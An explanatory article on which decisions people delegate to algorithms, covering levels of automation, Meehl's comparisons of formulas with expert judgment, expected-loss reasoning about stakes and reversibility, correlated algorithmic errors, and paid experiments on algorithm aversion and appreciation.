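# Which decisions people are willing to hand to algorithms, and why

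## What it means to delegate a decision to an algorithm

An algorithm is a step-by-step rule that turns data into an output, such as a score, a forecast or a choice. Some algorithms are short enough to work through on paper, like the income test for a tax credit. Others contain billions of numbers that a computer has fitted to past examples. Delegating a decision to an algorithm means letting it make the choice or carry it out, rather than only advise. People readily let a phone pick their route home, but many of them are reluctant to let a program read their scan or set a defendant's bail. Since the 1950s, psychologists, economists and legal scholars have studied which decisions people will delegate and whether those choices are sensible.

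### From advice to decisions nobody reviews

Delegation comes in degrees, and engineers have a scale for them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment by remote control. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, lists the ten levels. For a household that needs a new electricity contract, they would run like this:

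| Level | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing. The householder finds and compares the offers alone. |
| 2 | Lists every contract on the market. |
| 3 | Cuts the list to three or four. |
| 4 | Recommends one. |
| 5 | Recommends one and signs up for it if the householder agrees. |
| 6 | Gives notice that it will switch on Friday unless the householder objects. |
| 7 | Switches, then sends a notice. |
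| 8 | Switches, and reports the change only if the householder asks. |
| 9 | Switches, and reports the change only if its own rules call for a report. |
| 10 | Switches whenever it calculates a gain, and takes no instructions. |

Up to level 4 the program only advises. At level 5 it acts, but only if the householder approves. The step from 5 to 6 is especially large because at level 6 silence counts as consent. If she is away on holiday and doesn't respond, she keeps her old contract at level 5 but comes home to a new one at level 6. From level 7 upwards she can only react afterwards, so it matters whether the new contract has a cancellation period.

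*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a newer scale for AI agents, meaning programs that can browse, click and type on someone's behalf. Its five levels are named after the role left to the human. An "operator" shops for electricity herself and calls on the agent for help. A "collaborator" splits the work with it. A "consultant" lets the agent lead and answers its questions about, say, fixed prices or green power. An "approver" steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature. An "observer" can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

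Feng and colleagues argue that a program's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the program is. A very able agent can still have to ask before every step. If that is right, a person who turns an algorithm down may be objecting to its level of autonomy rather than to the algorithm itself. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) describes an experiment designed around this possibility. Participants imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. In one version they received advice and could refuse the transfer; in the other, the money left their account automatically. The researchers also wrote both versions for a human expert, since a client who lets a fund manager invest freely gives up control too.

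The ladder simplifies in two ways. First, one program can be at different levels for different parts of a job. Cummings notes that Parasuraman and his colleagues extended the ten levels from deciding to perceiving and acting, so a hospital program might analyse every scan unaided and leave the treatment entirely to a doctor. Second, the ladder describes the formal arrangement, which can differ from what people do. An approver who clicks yes without reading is in practice little more than an observer, one rung up. Feng and colleagues list this danger of "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open problems.

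### Decision-maker, affected person, observer

The householder chooses the arrangement and lives with the result, but in banks, hospitals and courts, one person chooses and another lives with the result. When a bank manager lets software judge loan applications, the manager is the decision-maker and the applicant is the affected person. Someone who reads about it in the newspaper is an observer, which here means an onlooker, not the user who reads the logs at Feng and colleagues' top level.

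The same woman could be a manager, an applicant and a newspaper reader in one week, and answer differently each time. As a manager she handles thousands of applications, so an error rate is meaningful to her, and she benefits from the hours saved. As an applicant she has only one application. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people on the receiving end care more about the effect on the individual than about the average. As a newspaper reader she has no stake in the decision and mostly judges fairness or blame. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, study this last kind of judgment, in which people condemn an algorithm's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a human. People can react this way without having to choose between an algorithm and a human themselves.

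It is unclear how much a person's role affects their willingness to hand a decision to an algorithm. Utz, Wolfers and Göritz cast people as either the decision-maker or the person affected in three scenarios. According to Filiz, Judek and colleagues, in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, the role made a significant difference in only one, the distribution of ventilators to Covid-19 patients. So we can't assume that patients and doctors always disagree, or that a study of doctors shows what patients think.

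### Meehl and the formula that nobody wanted

The first people known to have resisted algorithms were professionals, and the algorithms they resisted only added numbers together. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert weighing the facts in his head predicts better than a formula, when both have the same facts about a person and the same short list of possible outcomes.

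The earliest comparison Meehl found dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would break parole. Burgess gave each man a point for every favourable factor out of 21, such as age, type of offence and work history, and added up the points. As Recht recounts, only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. When the tally predicted a violation, it was right 51 percent of the time. One prison psychiatrist who also judged the men matched that rate, and another was right 30 percent of the time. For predictions of good behaviour, the tally and the psychiatrists were all right between 80 and 86 percent of the time. The tally covered every man, including the many whose cases the psychiatrists left undecided.

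By 1954 about 20 studies had compared formulas with expert judgment, and Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the formula did as well or better in every one. They reviewed 136 studies themselves, on subjects from cancer recovery to business failure, and counted a win only when the gap was roughly as large as 60 percent correct against 50 percent. The formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were ties. The ties are easy to forget when people describe this result as a rout, but in most of the studies the experts had more information than the formula and still could not beat it.

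Recht gives a short proof of why this keeps happening. Sort people into groups whose recorded facts are identical, and require the same forecast, p, for everyone in a group. Let q be the share of the group for whom the event happens. If S(p, 1) is the score for forecasting p when the event happens, and S(p, 0) the score when it does not, the group's average score is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0).

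Once the scoring method is fixed, the best prediction, p, depends only on q, the rate at which the outcome occurs in similar cases. Suppose 30 of 100 parolees with the same record reoffend. If the score is the number of correct yes-or-no predictions, the best policy is to predict "no" for all 100 and be right 70 times. If the score is the squared error, the best forecast is 0.3 for each parolee. Estimating q means counting past cases, and a formula counts more consistently than a person does. This argument holds only if the future resembles the past, and Recht warns that formulas in use become less accurate, sometimes within a few years.

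Delegating a decision to an algorithm also requires everyone to accept average results as the test. Meehl himself gave a counterexample, in which Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays but this Friday has a broken leg. A person can take the broken leg into account even if the statistical table has no column for it. Meehl proposed recording how often experts' exceptions turn out to be right, and ignoring them if that record is worse than the table's. Recht thinks this is unfair because choosing averages as the test already determines which method wins, and a family doctor or a trial judge may be weighing benefits that no score includes. Grove and Meehl reject this objection. They argue that giving people a less accurate decision because it feels warmer is using them for one's own comfort.

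Leaving aside the warmth of human contact, even a patient with a single tumour has better odds with the method that is right more often, unless she has some reason to think she is an exception. The broken-leg example, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, is a good argument for having someone look for such exceptions, but a much weaker one for giving a less accurate judge the final word.

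Most professionals did not change how they worked. Grove and Meehl suggest reasons including fear for jobs, injured self-image and a general dislike of computers that compete with human minds, but they mostly blame poor scientific education. They were partisans, and their account reflects it. Their explanations also concern decision-makers whose income and standing were at risk, so we can learn little from them about patients or parolees. The evidence of distrust was also mostly anecdotal for a long time. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that decades passed before anyone tested it. The experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that made "algorithm aversion" a familiar phrase date from 2015.

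### What counts as algorithm aversion

Researchers use the phrase "delegating a decision to an algorithm" for quite different things. For example, a patient might be able to choose whether a program or a doctor reads her scan, and pick the doctor.

Filiz and colleagues asked participants to play a businessperson choosing whether an algorithm or a human should carry out a service. Participants knew that the algorithm succeeded 70 percent of the time and the human 60 percent. They received €4 if the service succeeded, so the algorithm was worth €2.80 on average and the human €2.40. The researchers count choosing the human as algorithm aversion only when, as here, the algorithm is better and the person knows it. They call this choice, which costs participants 40 cents on average, a behavioural anomaly.

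Suppose a patient prefers a doctor to an algorithm without knowing how accurate either is. She is still averse to algorithms under the looser definitions common in the field. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) say in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that such a preference might or might not be a mistake, and there is no way to tell without the accuracy figures. They also describe a usage in which preferring the doctor counts as aversion even when the doctor is more accurate and the patient has chosen well.

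The number of people counted as averse to algorithms can depend heavily on the definition. Suppose 100 patients choose a doctor over a program, and only 20 of them know that the program is better. A loose definition that counts everyone who chose the doctor finds 100 cases of aversion, while a strict one that counts only those who knew the program was better finds 20. A headline about "widespread algorithm aversion" could be based on either number. If a hospital wanted to change these patients' minds, telling them that the program is better might be enough for 80 of them, but it would need another approach for the 20 who already know.

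A person who meets the strict definition has given up money or accuracy, but she may have got something in return. Schaap and colleagues treat control over a decision as something people value and may trade against a better outcome. On that view, 40 cents could be a fair price for having a human in charge. Sunstein and Gaffe write that strict aversion "appears to be a serious mistake", but add that there may be a good reason to favour a human in a particular case.

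*Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency. Logg and colleagues coined the term for giving more weight to the same advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. Others also use it for choosing the algorithm more often. This tendency can be a mistake too, as when a driver follows a satnav down a farm track.

### Kinds of evidence, and how to read an effect size

Stated acceptance is what people say they would accept, and revealed acceptance is what they do when the choice is real. The gap between the two is an old problem and is not specific to computers. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) gives everyday examples: physicians do not always prescribe the treatments they say they prefer, and house buyers who want a large lot end up buying a smaller one. The gap can also occur with algorithms. Schaap and colleagues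 cite work by Himmelstein and Budescu in which people said they preferred human advice, but this preference did not predict whose advice they used.

The kinds of evidence should be kept apart because each has different strengths and limits. A survey can cover a whole country and dozens of decisions, but the answers have no consequences for the respondent. Scenario experiments, in which people respond to a short story, share that weakness, but they let a researcher change one detail at a time, such as whether the patient might die. In paid experiments, people lose real money if they choose badly, but never much, and ethics boards won't let researchers put serious medical outcomes at stake. Records of systems in use capture real choices with real consequences, but they are the hardest to interpret. A person who lets an app invest her savings may trust it, or may simply find a human adviser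 too expensive. Theory can work out what a sensible person would do given the odds and the losses. That gives researchers a standard to compare people's choices against, but they still have to measure those choices.

To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers convert results into an effect size. The usual one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their average. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers recorded how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.45 for the algorithm label and 0.30 for the human label, with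 standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.35. Dividing the difference of 0.15 by the typical standard deviation of about 0.36 gives d = 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the algorithm group would have moved further than the average member of the other group, though the two groups would still overlap a great deal.

A negative d means that people preferred the human to the algorithm. Schaap and colleagues asked 211 people to choose between a human investment expert and an algorithm on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, which is 0.25 below the midpoint of 4 and so slightly favours the expert. Dividing −0.25 by the standard deviation of 2.34 gives d = −0.11, which is too small to distinguish from no preference in a sample of that size.

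A meta-analysis averages many such numbers, which reduces the effect of chance variation in single studies but doesn't correct for differences in definitions. If half the studies told participants that the algorithm was better and half didn't tell them which was better, the pooled d combines cases where people knowingly gave up better performance with cases where they may have given up nothing.

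## What matching delegation to stakes and reversibility would require

It sounds like common sense to let algorithms make small decisions that are easy to correct, and to keep humans in charge of big ones that are not. A simple formula can test whether that rule is a good one and whether people follow it. It is an illustration built from ordinary expected-value reasoning, and the numbers that go into it are invented:

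expected lasting loss = error rate × stakes × share of the loss that nobody can undo.

If a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who should get one, the stakes are what the refusal costs her, say €10,000. If she appeals and wins, she recovers some of that. Reversibility is a share rather than a yes or no, because few losses are wholly permanent or wholly repairable. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, since time runs only one way. An applicant who wins her appeal after six months has still gone without the loan for that time.

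### Stakes cancel out, but reversibility may not

Suppose a loan officer wrongly refuses 4 percent of sound applicants and an algorithm wrongly refuses 3 percent. Each wrongful refusal costs the applicant €10,000, and appeals undo 60 percent of that loss in both cases. The average cost per sound applicant is then 0.04 × €10,000 × 0.4 = €160 with the officer and €120 with the algorithm. If the stakes rise to €1 million, the figures become €16,000 and €12,000, and the algorithm is still a quarter cheaper. When both error rates are known and the other terms are equal, stakes can't change who should decide, because they multiply both costs by the same factor.

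Now suppose that appeals against the algorithm undo only 20 percent of the loss, perhaps because nobody at the bank can explain its refusals. Its lasting loss rises to 0.03 × 0.8, or 2.4 percent of the stakes, while the officer's stays at 0.04 × 0.4, or 1.6 percent. The officer is the better choice, although she makes more mistakes. For the algorithm to match her, appeals would have to undo about 47 percent of the loss from its errors.

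Reversibility is a reason to prefer a human or an algorithm only when one's mistakes are easier to undo than the other's. If a surgeon and a robot would both do permanent damage by removing the wrong kidney, the permanence doesn't favor either. So the argument "this can't be undone, therefore a human should do it" is incomplete without the claim that humans make fewer such mistakes or notice them sooner.

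The stakes make no difference to the choice only if they all rise in proportion, which is less likely when there are two kinds of error. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller rule for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect faults, based on how often each misses a fault or raises a false alarm, how much good right decisions do and how much harm wrong ones do, and how likely a fault is. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a tumour. A radiologist misses 10 tumours and wrongly flags 180 healthy people, while a program misses 20 and wrongly flags 45. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the program does less harm (145 units against 230). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the radiologist does less harm (680 against 1,045). A patient who wants a doctor "because it might be cancer" could be reasoning this way, though she would have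 to know that the doctor misses fewer tumours.

### When a check is worth its cost

Higher stakes justify more checking because they increase the loss a check can prevent without increasing its cost. Suppose a reviewer costs €12 per case and catches half of the algorithm's errors before they do harm. If the lasting loss from errors averages 2.4 percent of the stakes, she saves 1.2 percent. On a €100 decision she saves €1.20, so the bank loses money by employing her. At €1,000 she breaks even, and at €50,000 she saves €600. If the bank could undo more of the harm afterwards, the break-even point would rise. This assumes that she really looks at the cases, which becomes doubtful after months of correct decisions.

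Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, come to a similar view from management theory. They list the severity of a failure and its reversibility as separate features of a task. They want stricter limits on authority for sending an email than for drafting one, because sending can't be undone. They also note that closely monitoring high-consequence tasks costs money, and that a human may be cheaper once that cost is included. So stakes can, after all, affect who should decide, if the algorithm needs expensive supervision and the human doesn't.

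The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* tries to write this kind of matching into rules. Its 2023 text sorts federal decisions into four levels, from little impact, "reversible and brief", to very high impact, "irreversible and perpetual". A system may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The benchmark supports extra checking at the upper levels, but the directive goes further by giving the human the final decision regardless of whether the human or the system errs less often.

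*Article 7* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the law's list of high-risk systems, based partly on how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome. But in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. This may be prudent as law, but it merges how serious a mistake is with how easily it can be reversed. The benchmark treats these as separate questions, since a serious mistake can sometimes be corrected quickly.

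### Unknown accuracy and the value of waiting

The most common reason for caution is that people seldom know the error rates. Even a program that errs in 3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 test cases without a mistake. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify the common-sense rule, because a person who cares only about averages can put her best estimate into the formula, and the stakes cancel again. But learning the error rates becomes more valuable as the stakes rise. A €5,000 test is not worth running before a single €100 decision, but it is cheap relative to a €1 million one.

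The test cases may also differ from the cases the system later decides. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) observes that people usually have to commit to an AI system before they know which problems will arise, and that a more capable system will encounter different problems. High-stakes cases are often unusual, so an error rate from routine loans may be a poor guide to them.

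Quasi-option value is what economists now call the gain from finding out more before committing. Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied this gain in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, which considers the development of wild land whose value nobody yet knows. OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines it as the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the two immediate choices.

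Suppose a hospital could permanently replace its radiologists with a program that reads all its scans. It estimates an even chance of gaining €3 million or losing €2 million, so going ahead now is worth €0.5 million on average. A year's trial would cost €0.3 million and reveal which outcome to expect. The hospital would then go ahead only in the good case, so running the trial first is worth €1.5 million on average, less the €0.3 million cost, or €1.2 million. The €0.7 million advantage over going ahead now is the quasi-option value. If the trial could reveal nothing, the hospital would waste the €0.3 million.

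Researchers disagree about how fast to adopt AI, mainly because they make different assumptions about whether waiting reveals its harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that evidence of harm arrives with time, however many industries use the technology. They find that adoption should be gradual, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, because some users could not switch back after a disaster. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms are discovered only through use. Faster adoption can then be better if it is reversible, since people discover the harm sooner and stop, but there is still a reason for caution if adoption is irreversible.

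Each assumption holds for part of the hospital's problem. The hospital can measure accuracy on old scans without delegating anything, but it can't see how its staff will behave around the program until they use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a compromise in which an organisation runs a limited pilot to learn about its own case and leaves the larger commitment for later.

These models concern whether an institution can reverse the delegation, not whether anyone can reverse the delegated decisions. A hospital that lets a program read scans for a month can end the arrangement, but it can't go back and treat a tumour the program missed. *Metis AI* (2026) draws on Arrow and Fisher's work to list irreversible consequences as one of five features of tasks that resist AI. Arrow and Fisher's argument gives this less support than it seems to, because it is a reason to wait before any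 irreversible step when more information is coming, including a step taken by a human surgeon.

### Rare disasters, repeated errors and someone to answer for them

An error rate doesn't show how much each mistake costs. Suppose a human errs in 4 percent of cases and loses €1,000 each time, an average of €40 per case. An algorithm makes the same €1,000 errors in 3 percent of cases, but once in 100,000 cases it also makes a bizarre mistake that costs €2 million. Its usual errors average €30 per case and the bizarre ones add €20, for a total of €50, so the algorithm is worse. A trial of 1,000 cases would have only a 1 percent chance of including one of the bizarre mistakes. People who distrust a good track record when lives are at stake may have something like this in mind, although humans make bizarre mistakes too.

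Small decisions can also add up. Suppose a fraud filter screens 40 million card payments a month and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of them, each time doing lasting harm worth €2 in time and embarrassment. The stakes of each decision are low, but the total stake is €80 million a month. The expected loss is €400,000, compared with €30,000 for a single operation with €1 million at stake and a 3 percent chance of losing it. A cardholder thinking about her own payment has no reason to notice these totals. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* partly accounts for them by suggesting more frequent reviews where a system handles high volumes or affects many people.

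When one program makes all the decisions, its errors may also happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people apply for loans. If many loan officers each have an independent 3 percent chance of error in every case, they will wrongly refuse about 300 applicants, and almost always between 250 and 350. If a single program has a 3 percent chance of containing a fault that makes it refuse everyone, the average is still 300, but the actual number will be either 0 or 10,000. An appeals desk that can correct 300 refusals could not correct 10,000, so more of the loss would be permanent.

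A rejected applicant can also try another bank. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues that this protects people far less when firms' errors are correlated. If three banks each wrongly refuse a tenth of sound applicants and their errors are independent, all three will refuse one sound applicant in 1,000, but if they run the same program, all three will refuse one in ten.

Buying models from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 language models. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had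 ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1 percent would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably too weak for any recruiter to interview, so the 20 percent is not a measure of error.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about shared algorithms is overstated. If three people compete for two jobs, one goes without whether or not the firms share a ranking, and if rankings are random, each candidate's chance of missing out is one in three in both cases. This argument is convincing for hiring, where the number of places is roughly fixed, but much less so for loans or diagnoses. A bank, for example, can accept one sound applicant without refusing another. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one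 algorithm.

A shared fault should also be easier to repair than the separate faults of human drivers, because a company can send corrective software to its whole fleet. Recent experience with driverless taxis is mixed, though. Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin, and the company sent its fleet a software fix. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's 2026 entry on the case. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing.

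People may also want someone who must answer for the decision. The benchmark already includes part of this benefit, since an official who has to explain a refusal is more likely to correct it. The rest is the value people place on answerability itself, and its effect depends on how it grows with the stakes. In the bank example where appeals work equally well against the officer and the algorithm, the algorithm saves 0.4 percent of the stakes. If an answerable human is worth a flat €40 to the applicant, she should prefer the officer below €10,000 and the algorithm above it, which is the reverse of the common-sense rule. Answerability justifies caution at high stakes only if its value grows faster than the stakes do. That is plausible for decisions about liberty or life, but researchers would have to measure whether its value does grow that fast.

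### Tests for the evidence

The benchmark gives five tests of whether people match delegation to stakes and reversibility.

1. When people know both error rates and nothing else differs, raising the stakes should not move them towards the human. Filiz and colleagues designed experiments on this point.
2. Making only the algorithm's mistakes easier to undo should make people more willing to delegate. Making everyone's mistakes easier to undo should leave the choice between human and algorithm unchanged, though it gives people more reason to try an algorithm they don't yet know.
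3. Demand for checking should rise with the stakes and fall as mistakes become easier to undo, and people should carry out the checks they ask for.
4. If caution comes from doubts about accuracy or rare disasters, good evidence on those points should reduce it. Caution that survives such evidence must have another source, such as a wish for someone answerable or a dislike of algorithms as such.
5. People who set the rules for millions of small decisions should respond to the total stake, and to the chance that one fault affects every case, even if each decision looks trivial to the person it concerns.

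## Experiments in which people stake money on a human or an algorithm

The best-known paid experiments are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which let people stake a bonus on the predictions of either a statistical model or a human. People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even though it was more accurate than the human in all five studies. Seeing the model perform should have had the opposite effect if people avoid algorithms because they doubt their accuracy.

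### Watching a model make mistakes

In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers in a laboratory at the Wharton School. They read eight facts about each of a group of real business students, including test scores, essay quality and parents' education. They then predicted how well each student had done as a percentile, where 80 meant better than 80 percent of the class. The model's predictions were based on the same eight facts.

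The researchers split participants at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice predictions and learned the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15. A third saw its own errors and the model's side by side, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then made a binding choice between having their own predictions or the model's count for ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

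The model's predictions were off by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves. People who had seen the model's errors bet on themselves more often than those who had not.

The result held when the researchers changed the task and the human rival. In two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. They made nearly twice as much error as the model, but seeing it perform still made them less likely to bet on it. The result also held in a laboratory study of 354 people who chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so attachment to one's own judgment can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both the model's errors and the human's, and 610 of them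 saw the model outperform the human. Even these 610 were generally less keen on the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in the smaller airline study the difference could have been due to chance.

The size of the effect varied. The test statistics that Dietvorst and colleagues report imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of errors and betting on the human in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. Aversion was weakest where the model's lead over the human was largest. The lead may not be the reason, because the airline studies also drew on a different population and paid for a single prediction. But that explanation is consistent with a later series of experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, in which aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error got smaller or the human's got larger.

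The usual explanation is that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched it. People's confidence in their own predictions fell from 2.70 to 2.47 after practice, a drop that could be due to chance. Those who had watched the model reported about equal confidence in both forecasters, but most had bet on the human, so people seem to favor the human when they are equally confident in both.

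Some of the lost confidence was reasonable, however. In the larger airline study, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and themselves 17. The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2. Those who watched the model cut their estimate for it to 15, and those who practised cut their estimate for themselves to 8. Both estimates fell by about half, so people did notice their own errors, but they didn't treat them as a reason to let the model take over. The confidence ratings are also weaker evidence than they look, because participants gave them after placing their bets and may have been justifying their choice.

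### A small say in the result

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) gave some participants partial control over a model's predictions. In a laboratory study, 288 people predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test after learning that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32 percent chose to use the model. The share was 76 percent among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent among those who could overrule the model completely for 10 of the 20 students.

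The researchers then gave the same task to 816 people online, with smaller limits on how far they could adjust the model's predictions. When people couldn't adjust the predictions at all, 47 percent used the model. The share was 71 percent with a limit of 10 percentiles, 71 percent with a limit of 5 and 68 percent with a limit of 2. A two-percentile adjustment can remove at most about a ninth of a typical 17.5-percentile error, so it offers almost no protection against a bad prediction. People with this limit didn't use all of it, and moved the predictions by 1.33 percentiles on average.

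These participants mostly seemed to want some say rather than a chance to correct mistakes, since a person who wanted to correct mistakes should care how much she could correct. However, the smallest adjustment offered was two percentiles, so nobody knows whether half a percentile would have worked as well.

Letting people adjust a model's predictions gets more of them to use the model, which forecasts better than they do, but their adjustments can make its predictions less accurate. In another online study, 818 people made two rounds of predictions and chose their method for the second. Those who shifted the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left them unchanged (18.2). Those who saw the model's predictions and could depart from them freely missed by 20.3, and those who worked without the model missed by 24.5. People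 chose their own method, so some of the difference may come from careless forecasters choosing to work without the model.

Large adjustments could cancel the benefit. In an airline study of 1,040 people, letting people change 10 of the 20 predictions by any amount raised use of the model from 47 to 77 percent, but the group as a whole was no more accurate. That might be different for people who have information the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which supply-chain forecasters reduced error with large corrections but not with small ones.

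Having had some control also changed how people reacted to learning of errors. In the two-round study, participants learned after the first round how far off the predictions had been, and only those who had been unable to change anything became significantly less satisfied. In the second round, 30 percent of the people who had been allowed to adjust chose to use the model unaltered, compared with 12 percent of those who had not. This tolerance is useful when the model is reliable, but with a poor model it would leave people content with bad predictions.

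### Advice with an algorithm's name on it

While this work was drawing attention to aversion, Logg and colleagues found the reverse. Besides guessing weights from photographs, their participants forecast where songs would place on the Billboard chart and how attractive a stranger would find a potential date. For songs, 215 people moved their first estimates 37 percent of the way towards advice attributed to an algorithm and 21 percent of the way towards the same advice attributed to other people. For dates, 286 people moved 38 and 26 percent of the way. The team also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, offering a better chance at a $100 prize for accurate answers, and on average they expected people to prefer the human advice.

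The algorithm in these experiments was only an average of other people's guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the same number to either people or an algorithm. Participants reacted to the label without knowing how the algorithm worked.

In another experiment, 671 people learned how the advice they received was produced. The algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one of those people picked at random. Participants moved their estimates 34 percent of the way towards the algorithm's figure and 24 percent of the way towards the person's. According to Logg and colleagues, the best policy was to move all the way to the algorithm's figure and halfway to the person's. People therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but also fell further short of the best weight for it. Whether that counts as appreciation or aversion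 depends on whether the weight they gave the algorithm is compared with the weight they gave the person or with the best policy.

The team compared 70 national security professionals, most of them working for the US government, with 301 people recruited online. Both groups guessed a weight and forecast three events: Tesla's sales of electric cars in 2016, sanctions over a cyber attack, and the start of Britain's formal exit from the EU. The online group relied more on the algorithm than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either, which suggests that they were resisting advice in general more than algorithms in particular.

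Discounting the advice also seems to have made the professionals less accurate, since their forecasts were worse than the online group's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. But three events are weak evidence, and on one of them ignoring the advice did no harm because it was badly wrong. The advice put the chance of sanctions before the end of 2016 at 12 percent, and they were imposed on December 29.

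### How both results can be true

Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. The two sets of results would conflict only if "algorithm aversion" meant a general dislike of algorithms, which the 2015 experiments did not find.

People's bets also depend on who the human is. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task without showing them any track record. When the alternative was another participant, 88 percent bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when the alternative was themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated themselves more highly than a stranger.

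Betting also requires more than taking advice does. A person who moves a third of the way towards an algorithm's estimate still makes the decision, whereas one who stakes her bonus on it has delegated. Since several of the studies used the airline task, their results can stand side by side:

| Choice in the airline task | Share betting on the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Algorithm or another participant, no track record (Logg and colleagues) | 88% |
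| Algorithm or oneself, no track record (Logg and colleagues) | 66% |
| Algorithm or oneself, average error stated, no changes allowed (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 47% |
| Algorithm or oneself, average error stated, changes of up to five ranks allowed (Dietvorst and colleagues) | 75% |

The drop from 66 to 47 percent may not be due to the stated error, because the first two rows concern one prediction, the last two concern 20, and the samples and payments also differ. Comparisons within each study are more reliable. They show that changing the human alternative or allowing small corrections can change the share of people who choose the algorithm by more than 20 percentage points, even when the algorithm stays the same.

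### The hope of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. They propose that people feel a bigger difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 than between forecasts that miss by 10 and by 12.

People can prefer a worse forecaster if each additional unit of error bothers them less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's displeasure is the square root of the error. Her own forecasts are either exactly right or off by 16, with equal probability, so her average error is 8 and her average displeasure is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. An algorithm that is always off by 6 has a smaller average error but causes her more displeasure, √6 or about 2.45. She prefers her own forecasts because they are sometimes perfect.

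The experiments fit this account. Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, describes one in which participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast, even though its average performance and expected earnings were the same as those of other models. In others, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, yet people switched to their own forecasts as the researchers made the outcome harder to predict. Some did so even though they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

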